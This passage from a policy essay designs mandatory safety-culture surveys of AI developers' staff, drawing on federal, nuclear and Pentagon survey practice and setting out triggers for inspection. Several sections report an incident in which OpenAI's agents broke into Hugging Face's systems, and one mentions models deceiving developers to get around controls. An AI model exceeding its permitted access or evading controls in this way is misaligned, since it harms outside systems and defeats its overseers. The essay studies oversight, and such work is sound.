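|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, every year | One a year | 3 points | 16 months |
| All staff, every two years | One every two years | 3 points | 28 months |
| A different quarter of staff, every quarter | One a year | 6 points | 7 months |

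OPM argued for more frequent surveys when it stopped running the federal one. Its *Measure What Matters* calls annual surveys "sub-optimal" because priorities shift often and a yearly survey becomes a formality. That argument applies at least as well to AI developers. But while managers can use a rough quarterly figure to adjust their own team's plans, a regulator comparing companies needs a precise one. OPM has pointed to its quarterly "pulse" surveys as another source of feedback. According to Allwork.Space's *Lawmakers demand answers after Trump administration cancels federal employee workplace survey* (2026), OPM publishes their results without the full questionnaire or the underlying responses, so outsiders can't check whether a quarterly change is larger than chance would produce.

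Fatigue is harder to judge. OPM reports that response rates to the federal survey ranged from 41% to 52% between 2010 and 2019, and from 34% to 44% between 2020 and 2024. Yearly surveys may have worn people out, but the form had also grown to about 100 questions and the pandemic changed how federal employees worked, so the decline doesn't show that a 30-question form would tire AI staff. Rotating samples wouldn't tire them more than a yearly survey would, since each person would still get one invitation a year. Surveying everyone four times a year probably would, and if critics stopped responding first, the scores would improve.

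The survey's cost depends on how much of the work is repeated each round. In the invented example of a $1.2 million annual levy for 20,000 staff, $700,000 might pay for checking staff lists, testing the software and analysing results, and $500,000 for contacting and helping people. Quarterly samples would then incur the $700,000 four times a year and the $500,000 once, for a total of $3.3 million, or $165 a person instead of $60. A survey every two years would cost $30 a person per year.

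The strongest reason not to survey every quarter is that companies need time to act on the results. OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026) tells agencies to start preparing 8 to 12 weeks before launch and allows 2 to 6 weeks afterwards for analysis. A commentary on Federal News Network puts a whole round, including six weeks for collecting answers, at 24 weeks, nearly twice the length of a quarter. An administrator that repeats the same core questions every time could prepare much faster. A company can't speed up its response as easily, because hiring testers or giving them power over a release takes months, and staff need to see a few releases before they can tell whether anything has changed. With quarterly rounds, staff would often answer again before hearing what came of the last one, and would likely conclude that the survey has no effect.

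California's wildfire regulator struggled even with a yearly cycle, and the Legislature has since allowed a two-year cycle. Norway's offshore regulator also surveys workers every two years, which suits an industry where the same rigs operate for decades. With a two-year gap at an AI developer, many of the staff who gave a poor score would have left before the next survey, and those who stayed would have to remember when in that period they saw someone skip a test.

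US agencies once surveyed their staff every year but asked extra questions only every other year. The National Archives' *Annual Employee Survey* describes how OPM ran the longer survey in even-numbered years and the agency ran its own in odd-numbered ones. An AI regulator could similarly drop the rotating module and the company's own questions every other year. With a core of only 15 questions, though, the saving would be small, and it could take up to two years to add a question about a new risk.

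A full round every year is the best default. If it opened on 1 March and closed three weeks later, the regulator would publish the results in late July, leaving the company about seven months to act before the next round. The questions about events should then cover the period since the previous 1 March. If they started from 1 January, each round would miss the other ten months of the year.

### Extra rounds after a serious incident

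The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of whether a yearly round is enough. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems on the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported a wider pause in September.

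If a yearly survey had opened in March 2026, the regulator would have published OpenAI's scores in late July, just after the company admitted its part in the attack. Staff would have given every answer before the attack happened. Their answers might still have been useful, because if many staff had reported in March that AI agents were exceeding their limits, inspectors could have asked about containment before July.

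The next round would have opened in March 2027, more than seven months after the admission. By then staff would also have seen both pauses, the public resignation of a researcher at Anthropic and the dismissal of three safety researchers at OpenAI. A low score would have shown that staff were worried, but not whether the cause was the attack, the pauses or the dismissals. The dismissed researchers would have received at most a leavers' questionnaire. An extra round in the autumn could have separated some of these effects.

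**Who orders a survey round.** OpenAI chose the outsiders who examined the attack on Hugging Face and told them what to examine. OpenAI (2026) promised a review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. It then asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week included many of the key events, but a survey limited to it could not have shown whether staff had warned about the test environment in May.

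METR has since called for independent investigations with much wider access, including staff interviews, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Interviewers can ask 20 people what happened, and a survey can show how many other staff had seen similar problems.

The statute could oblige the administrator to open an extra round whenever a listed event occurs. The regulator would have 14 days to confirm that the event fits the definition, and the round would go ahead if it did not reply. The company should not decide whether to hold an extra round, and giving the regulator complete discretion would be little better, since it might spare a favoured company or harass one that had criticised the government.

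**Which events qualify.** SB 53's list of critical safety incidents is a tempting definition because companies already have to report them, but it is too narrow. Most of the list requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but lawyers could argue for months about whether the July attack fits that description. A survey law could list these events:

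- an AI system enters or damages computers outside the company without their owner's permission;
- someone steals a model, or a model copies itself beyond the company's control;
- the company has to report a critical safety incident under existing law;
- a court or regulator finds that the company punished someone for raising a safety concern.

New releases should not trigger an extra survey, although Brundage and colleagues include them as triggers for audits, because they happen too often and the core survey already has questions about the latest release. A pause in training should not trigger one either. OpenAI's pauses were a cautious response, and a company that expected every pause to bring an extra survey and more bad headlines would have a reason to keep training. Resignations and open letters are also poor triggers, because campaigners could organize them to force a survey.

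**When the clock starts.** The law could start the clock when the company tells a regulator or the public about the incident, whichever comes first. If the company is slow, the regulator could start it based on evidence from the victim. The clock could not have started on the day of the OpenAI attack, because the company did not yet know what its agents had done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the discovery to 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

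A survey round in the last week of July would mostly have measured how staff felt about the headlines. Waiting six weeks from OpenAI's announcement would have moved the opening to 1 September, after the company and the outside researchers had published their reports on 26 August. With a longer wait, memories would have faded and September's pause would have affected the answers. The questions should mostly be about conduct that investigators can check, such as whether a respondent had raised a concern about containment before 11 July and with whom. Asking whether people had felt worried would be less useful, since many will remember worrying once they know what happened.

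Comparing the company with others also helps, because staff across the industry read the same news. Suppose the example company had the incident, and its score fell from 70% in March to 58% in September. The administrator also invites a random quarter of the 17,000 staff at the other five developers, and their score falls from 70% to 65%. The example company's score fell seven points further, with a margin of error of just under four points. Part of the five-point fall elsewhere may reflect more than mood, since staff there may have checked their own test environments and found the same weakness. The next yearly round would show how much of each fall lasted.

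To limit survey fatigue, a company should have no more than one extra round in six months. If an event falls within eight weeks of the yearly round, that round could include the questions about it. A federal regulator should get approval for the incident questions in advance, as it would for the yearly module.

### How a mandated survey can lapse

A legal duty does not guarantee that a survey takes place. A 2003 act (text on Justia) requires each US federal agency to survey its employees every year and publish the results. But the act sets no date or penalty, provides no money, and does not require the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to run a survey itself. The 31 December deadline appears only in OPM's regulation (FindLaw, *Availability of results*), which OPM can rewrite. OPM took more than three years to bring the first version into force.

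In February 2025, OPM postponed that year's Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) from May, saying it wanted to reduce the burden on agencies busy with the president's priorities (Bravender, *Trump team punts fed morale survey*, 2025). In the same memo, it announced that it would remove 13 questions on diversity and inclusion. In August it cancelled the 2025 survey, and its director, Scott Kupor, said OPM needed more time to remove those questions. Observers told Government Executive that the job could have taken "an hour" (*OPM will forego FEVS in 2025, despite law requiring it*, 2025). The Department of Veterans Affairs also ran no survey of its own, because its leaders were confident that most staff were happy with its direction (Air Force Times, *VA cancels plans for employee satisfaction survey this year*, 2025).

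MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Press OPM for Details on 2026 FEVS* reports that the cancellation of the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) was the first since 2002. About 317,000 employees left the government that year, so the survey's results would have been especially interesting.

In July 2026 OPM made agencies responsible for their own surveys, and in November it formally ended the central one. As of early December 2026, agencies must still survey their staff every year. They have until 31 December to send out their 2026 surveys, and any that start on or after 30 November must use the new core questions, as Sandiford reports. *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* (Kupor, 2026) requires agencies to send their results to OPM within 90 days of finishing, so government-wide results are unlikely before spring 2027, about three years after the last ones. OPM had complained that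 the central survey was costly. The Partnership for Public Service, the non-profit that criticised the new questions, doubts that the change will save money if more than 70 agencies have to arrange contracts separately.

The Partnership ran a substitute survey in late 2025. FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* reports that it received 11,000 responses, compared with 674,000 in the last official round. The two surveys are not directly comparable. Don Kettl, a public policy scholar, told Government Executive that agencies collect data, act on it and measure again, and that breaking this cycle undermines the process. He wondered whether the government would have to start over.

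A statute for AI developers could prevent several of these failures. It should set the opening date and require the administrator to open the survey then without anyone's permission. If the regulator has not approved a revised form three months before that date, the administrator should use the previous year's form. This rule would have dealt with OPM's stated reason for cancelling, since an unfinished revision would have delayed only the new questions. The statute should assign the duty to run the survey to one named body and let state attorneys general and covered staff ask a court to enforce it.

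The survey's funding also needs protection. Money that US federal agencies collect normally goes to the Treasury, so Congress would have to let the regulator spend the levy on the survey without a yearly vote. Collecting the levy a year in advance would keep one round funded during a budget dispute. A contract of about five years would make cancellation expensive, though a determined government could still pay to cancel.

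The core questions need similar protection, because a regulator can run the survey every year and still end the series by replacing them. The federal core has shrunk from 45 questions to ten. The statute should limit how fast the questions can change and bar the regulator from cutting the core below a set number without a vote of the legislature.

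## Linking results to inspection

A statute can require an annual survey without attaching any consequences to a bad result. To link results to inspection, it must define which results trigger one and give the regulator the power to find out why staff answered as they did. How far the regulator may go in response to a score depends on how much the score proves.

### What a score can support

If 1,260 of the example company's 1,800 respondents answer a question favourably, the score is 70%. The sampling error is only about 1 point, but 1,200 people did not answer, so the favourable share among all 3,000 staff could be from 42% to 82%. A company with ten times the staff and the same response rate would have a smaller sampling error but an equally wide range.

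The law should base its trigger on the score among respondents and leave the regulator to consider how different the non-respondents' views would have to be to change the result. Suppose it instead told the regulator to act when fewer than 60% of all staff hold a favourable view. At a 60% response rate, the regulator could be certain of that only if the score among respondents were below 33%, because the 40% who did not respond might all hold favourable views. A company where half the respondents were afraid to speak up would not meet that test. If the score among respondents is 70%, the figure for all staff falls below 60% only if fewer than 45% of non-respondents hold a favourable view, which is more than 25 points below the respondents' score. A gap that large is plausible at a company where people are afraid to open the form, and much less so at one where they are merely busy.

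Inspectors can find out which it is by interviewing people drawn at random from the full staff list, since about four in ten of them will not have answered the survey.

### Whether scores predict trouble

The best evidence comes from American nuclear power. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared staff opinion at 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country, with each site's safety record. Two of the three worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, and the third worked for the industry's safety institute, which owns the survey data. In summer 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen workers per site. Of the 6,333 invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site.

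The study averaged each site's answers to 60 statements, then compared the averages with 11 indicators for 2010 and the same 11 for 2011. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems.

| Indicator | Correlation in the same year | Correlation a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
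| Safety complaints from staff to the NRC | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23* | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Injuries to workers | 0.01* | −0.25* |

*Chance could explain this result.

Six of the 11 indicators were clearly correlated with survey scores in the same year, and seven were a year later. These correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so scores accounted for between 7% and 21% of the variation between sites.

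If the NRC had sent extra inspectors to the 16 sites with the lowest scores, about a quarter of the total, a correlation of −0.3 implies that about six of those sites would have been among the 16 worst performers a year later. This assumes that scores and performance both followed a bell curve. Choosing 16 sites at random would have found about four. The survey would have improved the choice, but about ten of the 16 visits would have gone to sites outside the worst quarter.

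Some of the links are also weaker evidence than they look. Unhappy workers may both rate their employer poorly and complain to the NRC, in which case the survey and the complaints partly measure the same thing. Low morale can lead to a bad year, but a bad year can also lower morale, and a single survey cannot show which came first. Some results did not last, such as the correlation between workers' view of their training and emergency shutdowns, which weakened from −0.46 in 2010 to −0.09 in 2011. Statements about the respondent's own sense of responsibility averaged 6.54 out of 7 and predicted very little, so an inspection trigger should not rely on questions that ask people to judge themselves.

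Figures from other industries are similar. Morrow and colleagues summarise three reviews of earlier studies, which found correlations between −0.22 and −0.39 with accidents and injuries. The correlations with safe behaviour were stronger, from 0.43 to 0.61, but workers reported their own behaviour. Studies that followed workplaces over time had mixed results. In one, safety climate predicted how safely hospital staff behaved but not their accident rate in the following year. Another covered only 13 offshore installations, too few to show anything clearly.

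Nobody knows whether survey scores predict anything at an AI developer, and a regulator would need a long time to find out. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 organisations. Eight developers would need more than ten yearly rounds to produce that many results, and results from the same company in successive years are not really independent evidence. In the meantime, the nuclear study supports using a survey to decide where to inspect first, but not treating a low score as proof of danger.

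### Choosing a trigger

The regulator could act on six kinds of signal, and each of them misfires in a different way.

| Trigger | Example | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | Fewer than 50% say they can raise a concern safely | A company at 51% escapes every year |
| Fall since the last round | The score drops from 70% to 64% | A company that stays at 35% never sets it off |
| Rank among companies | The lowest score of eight | Someone is always last, even if all eight are excellent |
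| Gap between safety staff and managers | 33% of testers and 80% of managers say testers can delay a release | Managers are usually more positive, so a modest gap is normal |
| Low response rate or signs of coaching | Only 30% of staff answer | Staff may simply be busy, or a campaign may have told them not to reply |
| Regulator's judgement | A middling score after two reported incidents | A regulator can spare a favoured company or pursue a critic |

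A fixed floor is easy to understand, but for opinion questions any number would be a guess, because Morrow and colleagues found no established line between a healthy and an unhealthy safety culture and did not propose one. A floor makes more sense for questions about what staff have seen. If more than, say, 10% of the people in a position to know report that someone skipped a planned safety test, the regulator has a reason to ask for the test records, whatever the national average is.

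With so few companies to compare, the gap between safety staff's and managers' answers is a useful signal because it can be measured within one company. APRA, Australia's bank regulator, found such a gap when it compared executives with risk and compliance staff. If 20 of 60 testers and 120 of 150 managers at the example company answer favourably, the gap is 47 points, with a margin of error of about 14. The company can't blame the gap on having staff who are hard to please, because both groups work there. The regulator would still compare the gap with the usual one at other developers, since managers in most organisations answer more favourably than the people below them.

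Low response rates and coaching are stronger evidence of problems with the survey than of problems with the company's models, so it makes sense to investigate how the company handled the survey, for instance by checking whether its filters blocked the invitations.

Judgement is the only trigger that can take account of everything a regulator knows, including incident reports and whistleblowers' complaints. It is also the easiest to abuse or neglect. The law could let any of the numerical triggers start a mild response automatically and leave the regulator to judge whether to go further. A regulator that chose not to go further would have to publish its reasons.

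### Counting the false alarms

Eight companies and ten themes, such as fear of retaliation or time for testing, make 80 tests in each round. Suppose the regulator looks for falls and sets the threshold so that chance alone sets off any one test 2.5% of the time. Then, even if nothing has changed anywhere, it should expect

80 × 0.025 = 2 false alarms

in every round. The chance of at least one is 87%. If one company has really become worse by four points on three themes, and each company has 1,800 respondents, the rule would catch each of those falls about three times in four. An average round would then produce about two real alarms and two false ones, and the regulator could not tell them apart from the scores.

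It could require the same signal in two independent rounds. The chance of a false alarm on one test is then 0.025 × 0.025, and the expected number is

80 × 0.025² = 0.05

or one false alarm in 20 yearly rounds. The cost is a year's delay, which is a long time at a company that may release several models in between.

The two rounds also have to be independent tests. If the regulator compares both with the same earlier year, a score that was high by chance in that year can trigger both alarms, and the expected number of false alarms is closer to 0.4. Waiting a year also removes only errors due to chance, because a misleading question or a group of wary staff who never answer will distort both rounds in the same direction.

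There are quicker ways to reduce false alarms. With 1,800 respondents, raising the threshold from a three-point fall to a five-point fall also gives about 0.05 false alarms, but the regulator would then miss a real four-point fall nearly three times in four. Alternatively, it could act only when a company sets off two of its ten tests in the same round. If the themes were unrelated, that would wrongly flag a company about once in five rounds. The true rate would be higher because the themes are related, as a person who fears retaliation will often also doubt the testers' authority.

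Testing every department separately would give the regulator too many false alarms. If each of the eight companies had 40 departments and the regulator applied the 2.5% rule to all of them, it should expect 8 false alarms a round. The regulator should therefore use company scores to decide whether to ask questions, and department scores to decide where to ask them.

A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a letter. The regulator can accept two false alarms a year at that stage, and require a repeat of the signal or other supporting evidence before it orders anything expensive.

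### How the NRC comes to ask for a culture assessment

The NRC starts with inspectors' findings and asks about a plant's culture only after enough findings have accumulated. It doesn't use survey scores to decide which plants to inspect.

Under the NRC's manual *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (May 2026 version), inspectors grade findings by their importance to safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red (high). They can also trace a finding to one of three "cross-cutting areas": human performance, how well the company identifies and fixes problems, and the "safety conscious work environment", in which workers feel free to raise concerns.

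Twice a year the NRC's regional office counts each site's findings for the previous 12 months. The process then goes as follows:

1. If a site has at least 20 findings in human performance, or at least 12 in identifying and fixing problems, the office names this as a theme in its letter to the company.
2. If the theme appears again six months later, the office names it again and considers whether to check on the company's repairs.
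3. The third letter in a row opens a formal "cross-cutting issue" and states what the company must do to close it.
4. If the next letter still lists the issue, the office can ask the company for an independent safety culture assessment.

At least 18 months therefore pass between the first letter and the request. The standard for independence is modest, because the assessors can be the company's own staff from another plant, provided they have no responsibility for what they assess. NRC inspectors then examine the assessors' method and hold their own interviews and focus groups with workers.

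When the subject is fear of speaking up, a single finding is enough for a theme if it affected more than one person, and so is enforcement action over discrimination against a worker. But the NRC allows more time for repair because, according to the manual, such problems take longer to appear and to correct. It opens an issue only with the fourth letter in a row and can wait two more letters before requesting an assessment, so two and a half years may go by. At an AI developer, much of the staff could change in that time.

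Serious findings lead to an assessment much faster. One yellow finding, or a yellow result on a numerical indicator that the company reports, triggers a deeper inspection. If that inspection shows that weak culture contributed to the problem and the company failed to recognise it, the NRC can request an independent assessment. Several yellow results or one red one put the plant in a higher category. The NRC then expects the company to commission an assessment by a third party from outside the company. It also assesses the culture itself, although it can rely on the third party's work after checking it. The NRC records the company's promises in a formal letter and keeps the plant under extra oversight until inspectors confirm that the company kept them. If the NRC loses confidence that the company can run the plant safely, it orders a shutdown.

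Two features of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) plant oversight would suit an AI regulator. First, published rules determine how the agency responds to findings. Staff who want a stricter or more lenient response need approval from the Executive Director for Operations, who ranks below the commissioners and must tell them of each departure from the rules. The agency publishes the memorandum explaining each departure. Second, written rules cover how extra oversight ends. The NRC notes that real improvement usually takes longer than several quarters, and it can keep extra oversight of a plant for up to two years after the original findings are closed.

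However, the number of findings depends on how hard inspectors look. In March 2026 the NRC voted to scale back its oversight process. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cut in routine inspection hours at 38%, including some changes already made and others still proposed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates*, the commission also expects to record fewer findings of very low importance. A site could then drop below 20 findings without becoming any safer. Even in 2010, when inspectors had more hours, the average site had about eight findings in human performance, so a threshold of 20 would have picked out only extreme cases. NRC commissioners have told their staff to reconsider the thresholds, but it is unclear whether the May manual already reflects that.

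An NRC review team once recommended allowing the agency to assess culture itself one category earlier, for plants with white findings, if circumstances justified it. The May manual's instructions for that category do not mention this option.

A survey can give an AI regulator the early signals that the NRC gets from its inspectors. The regulator could not copy the NRC's process, because it has no inspectors inside the companies and no steady supply of findings to count.

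### How the Pentagon used a survey to choose bases

The US military has used survey scores to decide which bases to visit. Its climate survey, which Congress requires, asks service members and civilian staff about trust in leaders, harassment, heavy drinking and other topics. More than a million people take it each year, according to OPA, the Pentagon office that manages it. In February 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered visits to selected bases to see how well they prevented sexual assault, harassment and suicide. The department had to choose the bases quickly, and the pandemic had delayed its other surveys, so it relied mainly on the climate survey.

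The Department of Defense's *Installation Evaluation Methodology* explains the calculation. Between January and April 2021, the department received 719,849 responses from 7,142 units, and it could match 78% of the units to a base. It scored each unit on 11 risk factors and 11 protective factors. The score for a protective factor was the share of favourable answers minus the share of unfavourable ones. For a risk factor, the subtraction was reversed, so a high score meant more risk. In one unit at an anonymous base, 72.9% of respondents described their organisation as cohesive and 12.2% did not, so the unit scored 0.61 for cohesion.

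The department then averaged the units at each base, giving more weight to those with more respondents. It left out units with fewer than 16 respondents. The anonymous base, with 399 respondents in five units, scored 0.72 on cohesion. This was higher than 484 of the 744 bases and put it at the 65th percentile. Its percentiles averaged 61 across the 11 protective factors and 39 across the 11 risk factors. Analysts looked at individual factors and at differences between units and between groups such as men and women, after which bases with extreme results became candidates for a visit.

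The anonymous base's average also hid a weak unit. The smallest unit, with 21 respondents, scored only 0.38 on cohesion, but the base as a whole still came out better than most. The analysts looked at individual units to catch such cases.

The 22 factors also contained less information than their number suggests. Across bases, the risk and protective scores had a correlation of −0.90, so a base that did badly on one set nearly always did badly on the other. Likewise, if a company does badly on six opinion questions, an AI regulator should be careful not to count them as six pieces of evidence.

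The Department of Defense's *2023 OSIE Summary* describes the first visits as a pilot, and in March 2022 Austin ordered further rounds every two years. By then the department had reduced its reliance on the climate survey. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *OSIE Resilience Index Methodology* (2024) combines it with a separate survey on sexual assault and harassment, records of reported assaults, suicides and domestic abuse, and data on health in the surrounding county. The climate survey has 45% of the weight in the original index, and 61% or 56% in two alternative versions. The case for visiting a base is stronger if it scores badly under all three versions than under only one.

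According to its *2021 On-Site Installation*, the Department of Defense designed the visits to detect risks early so that leaders could correct them. It did not treat the scores as final judgments. DEOMI, the military institute that then ran the survey, warned on the cover of a report on one ship's crew against taking management or disciplinary action on the results alone (DEOMI 2018). DEOMI (2017) also noted that the services typically require commanders to use other methods too, such as interviews or focus groups.

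Ranking made sense for the Pentagon because it had 744 bases and could visit only a few. An AI regulator would have perhaps eight companies and could afford to visit each one every year or two. It should, because staff at a company with a good score may all overlook the same danger, and because routine visits show whether poor scores go with poor practice. The regulator would then use the survey to decide how soon each visit happens, how long it lasts and which departments inspectors see first. Using scores to decide whether to visit a company at all would save little money and would let a company avoid inspection by coaching its staff's answers.

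### A ladder of responses

A regulator that can only send a letter or stop a release will usually send a letter. It needs steps in between, and the law should state what triggers each one.

| Step | What opens it | EU AI Act | Illinois audit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written questions to the company | Any one trigger | Article 91 | Left to the Attorney General's general powers |
| 2. Documents, such as test records and release decisions | A poor answer, or staff reports of skipped tests | Article 91 | The auditor can see material reasonably necessary for the audit |
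| 3. Confidential interviews with staff | Documents that conflict with what staff reported, or a repeated trigger | Not mentioned | The auditor could hold them but need not |
| 4. Outside audit of safety management | Interviews that support the survey | Article 92, but only for evaluating a model | Yearly from 2028, whatever the survey shows |
| 5. Binding order | A proven breach, or a refusal to fix a problem | Article 93 | Through the courts |

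If a yearly survey closed in late March, the regulator would see the company scores in late June, four weeks before the public. It could send its questions within 14 days and ask for documents in August. Interviews would take place in September and October, and an audit could report by January. Staff would know before the next survey opened in March that somebody had acted on the last one.

The interviews are the most important step and the easiest to compromise. The regulator should choose whom to interview. In California, PG&E picked the employees whom the state's assessor interviewed. Twenty interviews are often enough. If ten people in a department of 100 saw a skipped test, 20 interviewees chosen at random would include at least one of them nine times in ten. The regulator should also invite some people from departments with ordinary scores. Managers never see the results of units with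 fewer than 25 respondents, but if one small unit received a series of invitations, they could infer that it had scored badly. Company lawyers should not be present, and the survey law's protection against retaliation should cover what people tell the interviewers.

The EU has strong powers at the bottom and top of this ladder but a gap in the middle. For the first two steps, the Commission can demand documents and information, and it can fine a company that ignores the request or gives misleading answers up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention staff interviews. Article 92 lets the AI Office and its experts evaluate a model, so they could test whether it helps people make weapons, but not whether the team that tested it was afraid to report the result. Article 93 lets the Commission require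 a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The Commission can order risk reduction only if a model evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, so a survey could lead to such an order only indirectly.

Illinois has the reverse problem. Its auditor examines the company as an organisation, which is the right response to poor survey results, but the company chooses the auditor, and audits happen on a fixed schedule. A survey law there could require the auditor to read the survey results, explain any conflict with its own findings, and interview staff in the departments with the lowest scores. That would cost little, because the audit has to happen anyway. In California, where the regulator has no power to inspect, a survey law would have to create every step above the letter.

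Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for specifying how thorough the outside audit should be. The levels describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. They can ask for governance records and staff interviews at a depth that suits the level. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

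An audit that follows a bad survey should meet the second audit level, though that level relies on the company's word about as much as the first. No level can yet rule out deception. This makes staff answers more valuable, because they are among the few kinds of evidence that reach the regulator without passing through the company's management.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that each audit should list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and that a conclusion should lapse when one of its assumptions stops being true. A survey could test some of these assumptions. Suppose an auditor concludes in January that the example company's release process is sound, on the assumption that testers can delay a release. If the share of testers who believe they can falls from 70% to 33% in March, that part of the audit would lapse, and the auditor would have to look again. A clause in the audit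 contract would be enough to arrange this, without a new trigger.

A company under closer inspection also needs a way to return to routine inspection. A better survey score the following year should not be enough, because managers under investigation have the strongest reason to coach staff on their answers. The regulator could set written conditions at the start, as the NRC does, and choose ones that inspectors can check, such as a record of releases that testers delayed.

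### Whether a score alone should ever bring a penalty

Most people who think about such surveys would say that a score alone should never trigger a fine, and the case for that rule is strong. A score of 70% among respondents could mean anything from 42% to 82% among all staff. Even in nuclear power, where the evidence is best, most sites flagged by low scores would not have been among the worst performers a year later. Fines would also make the scores less accurate, because managers would have a reason to coach staff on their answers, and employees who own shares would pay part of any fine that their honest answers led to. Staff who wanted to stop their employer's work could also give falsely low scores to trigger a fine.

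A rule that 60% of a company's staff must feel safe would also be unfair. A company can obey a rule against skipping planned tests, but it cannot control how its staff feel, and their feelings may be a response to something that happened at a rival.

The best argument against the rule is that it gives the most protection to the companies that silence their staff most thoroughly. Where people are too frightened to write anything down, an inspector may find no emails, complaints or record of a skipped test, and so lack the evidence the law requires before enforcement. If only 20% of the example company's staff said for three years running that they could raise a concern safely, it would be absurd to conclude from spotless documents that nothing was wrong.

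That case justifies more investigation, but a fine would be a poor response. The regulator could interview far more people, including recent leavers, who have less to lose, and put an outside auditor in the company for several months. After the third bad round, it could also shift part of the burden of proof to the company, which would have to show that its reporting channels work. If the company couldn't, the regulator could order it to replace them with an outside channel. These measures would be unwelcome, but they would address the fear directly.

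A defender of the strict rule might reply that these steps amount to penalties. A compulsory audit might cost the company $2 million and delay a release, which may hurt it more than a small fine. That objection is fair, so a single score should trigger only the first two steps, which take some staff time. Interviews should require a repeated signal or a conflict with documents. An outside audit should require support from the interviews, and an order should require a breach or a refusal. Illinois companies would face an audit in any case.

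The rule against penalties should not protect companies that interfere with the survey. Leaving 500 people off the staff list, telling employees how to answer, trying to identify respondents and giving the regulator false replies are all acts that a law can define and an investigator can prove. Fines should be large enough that a company is worse off hiding a bad score than receiving one.
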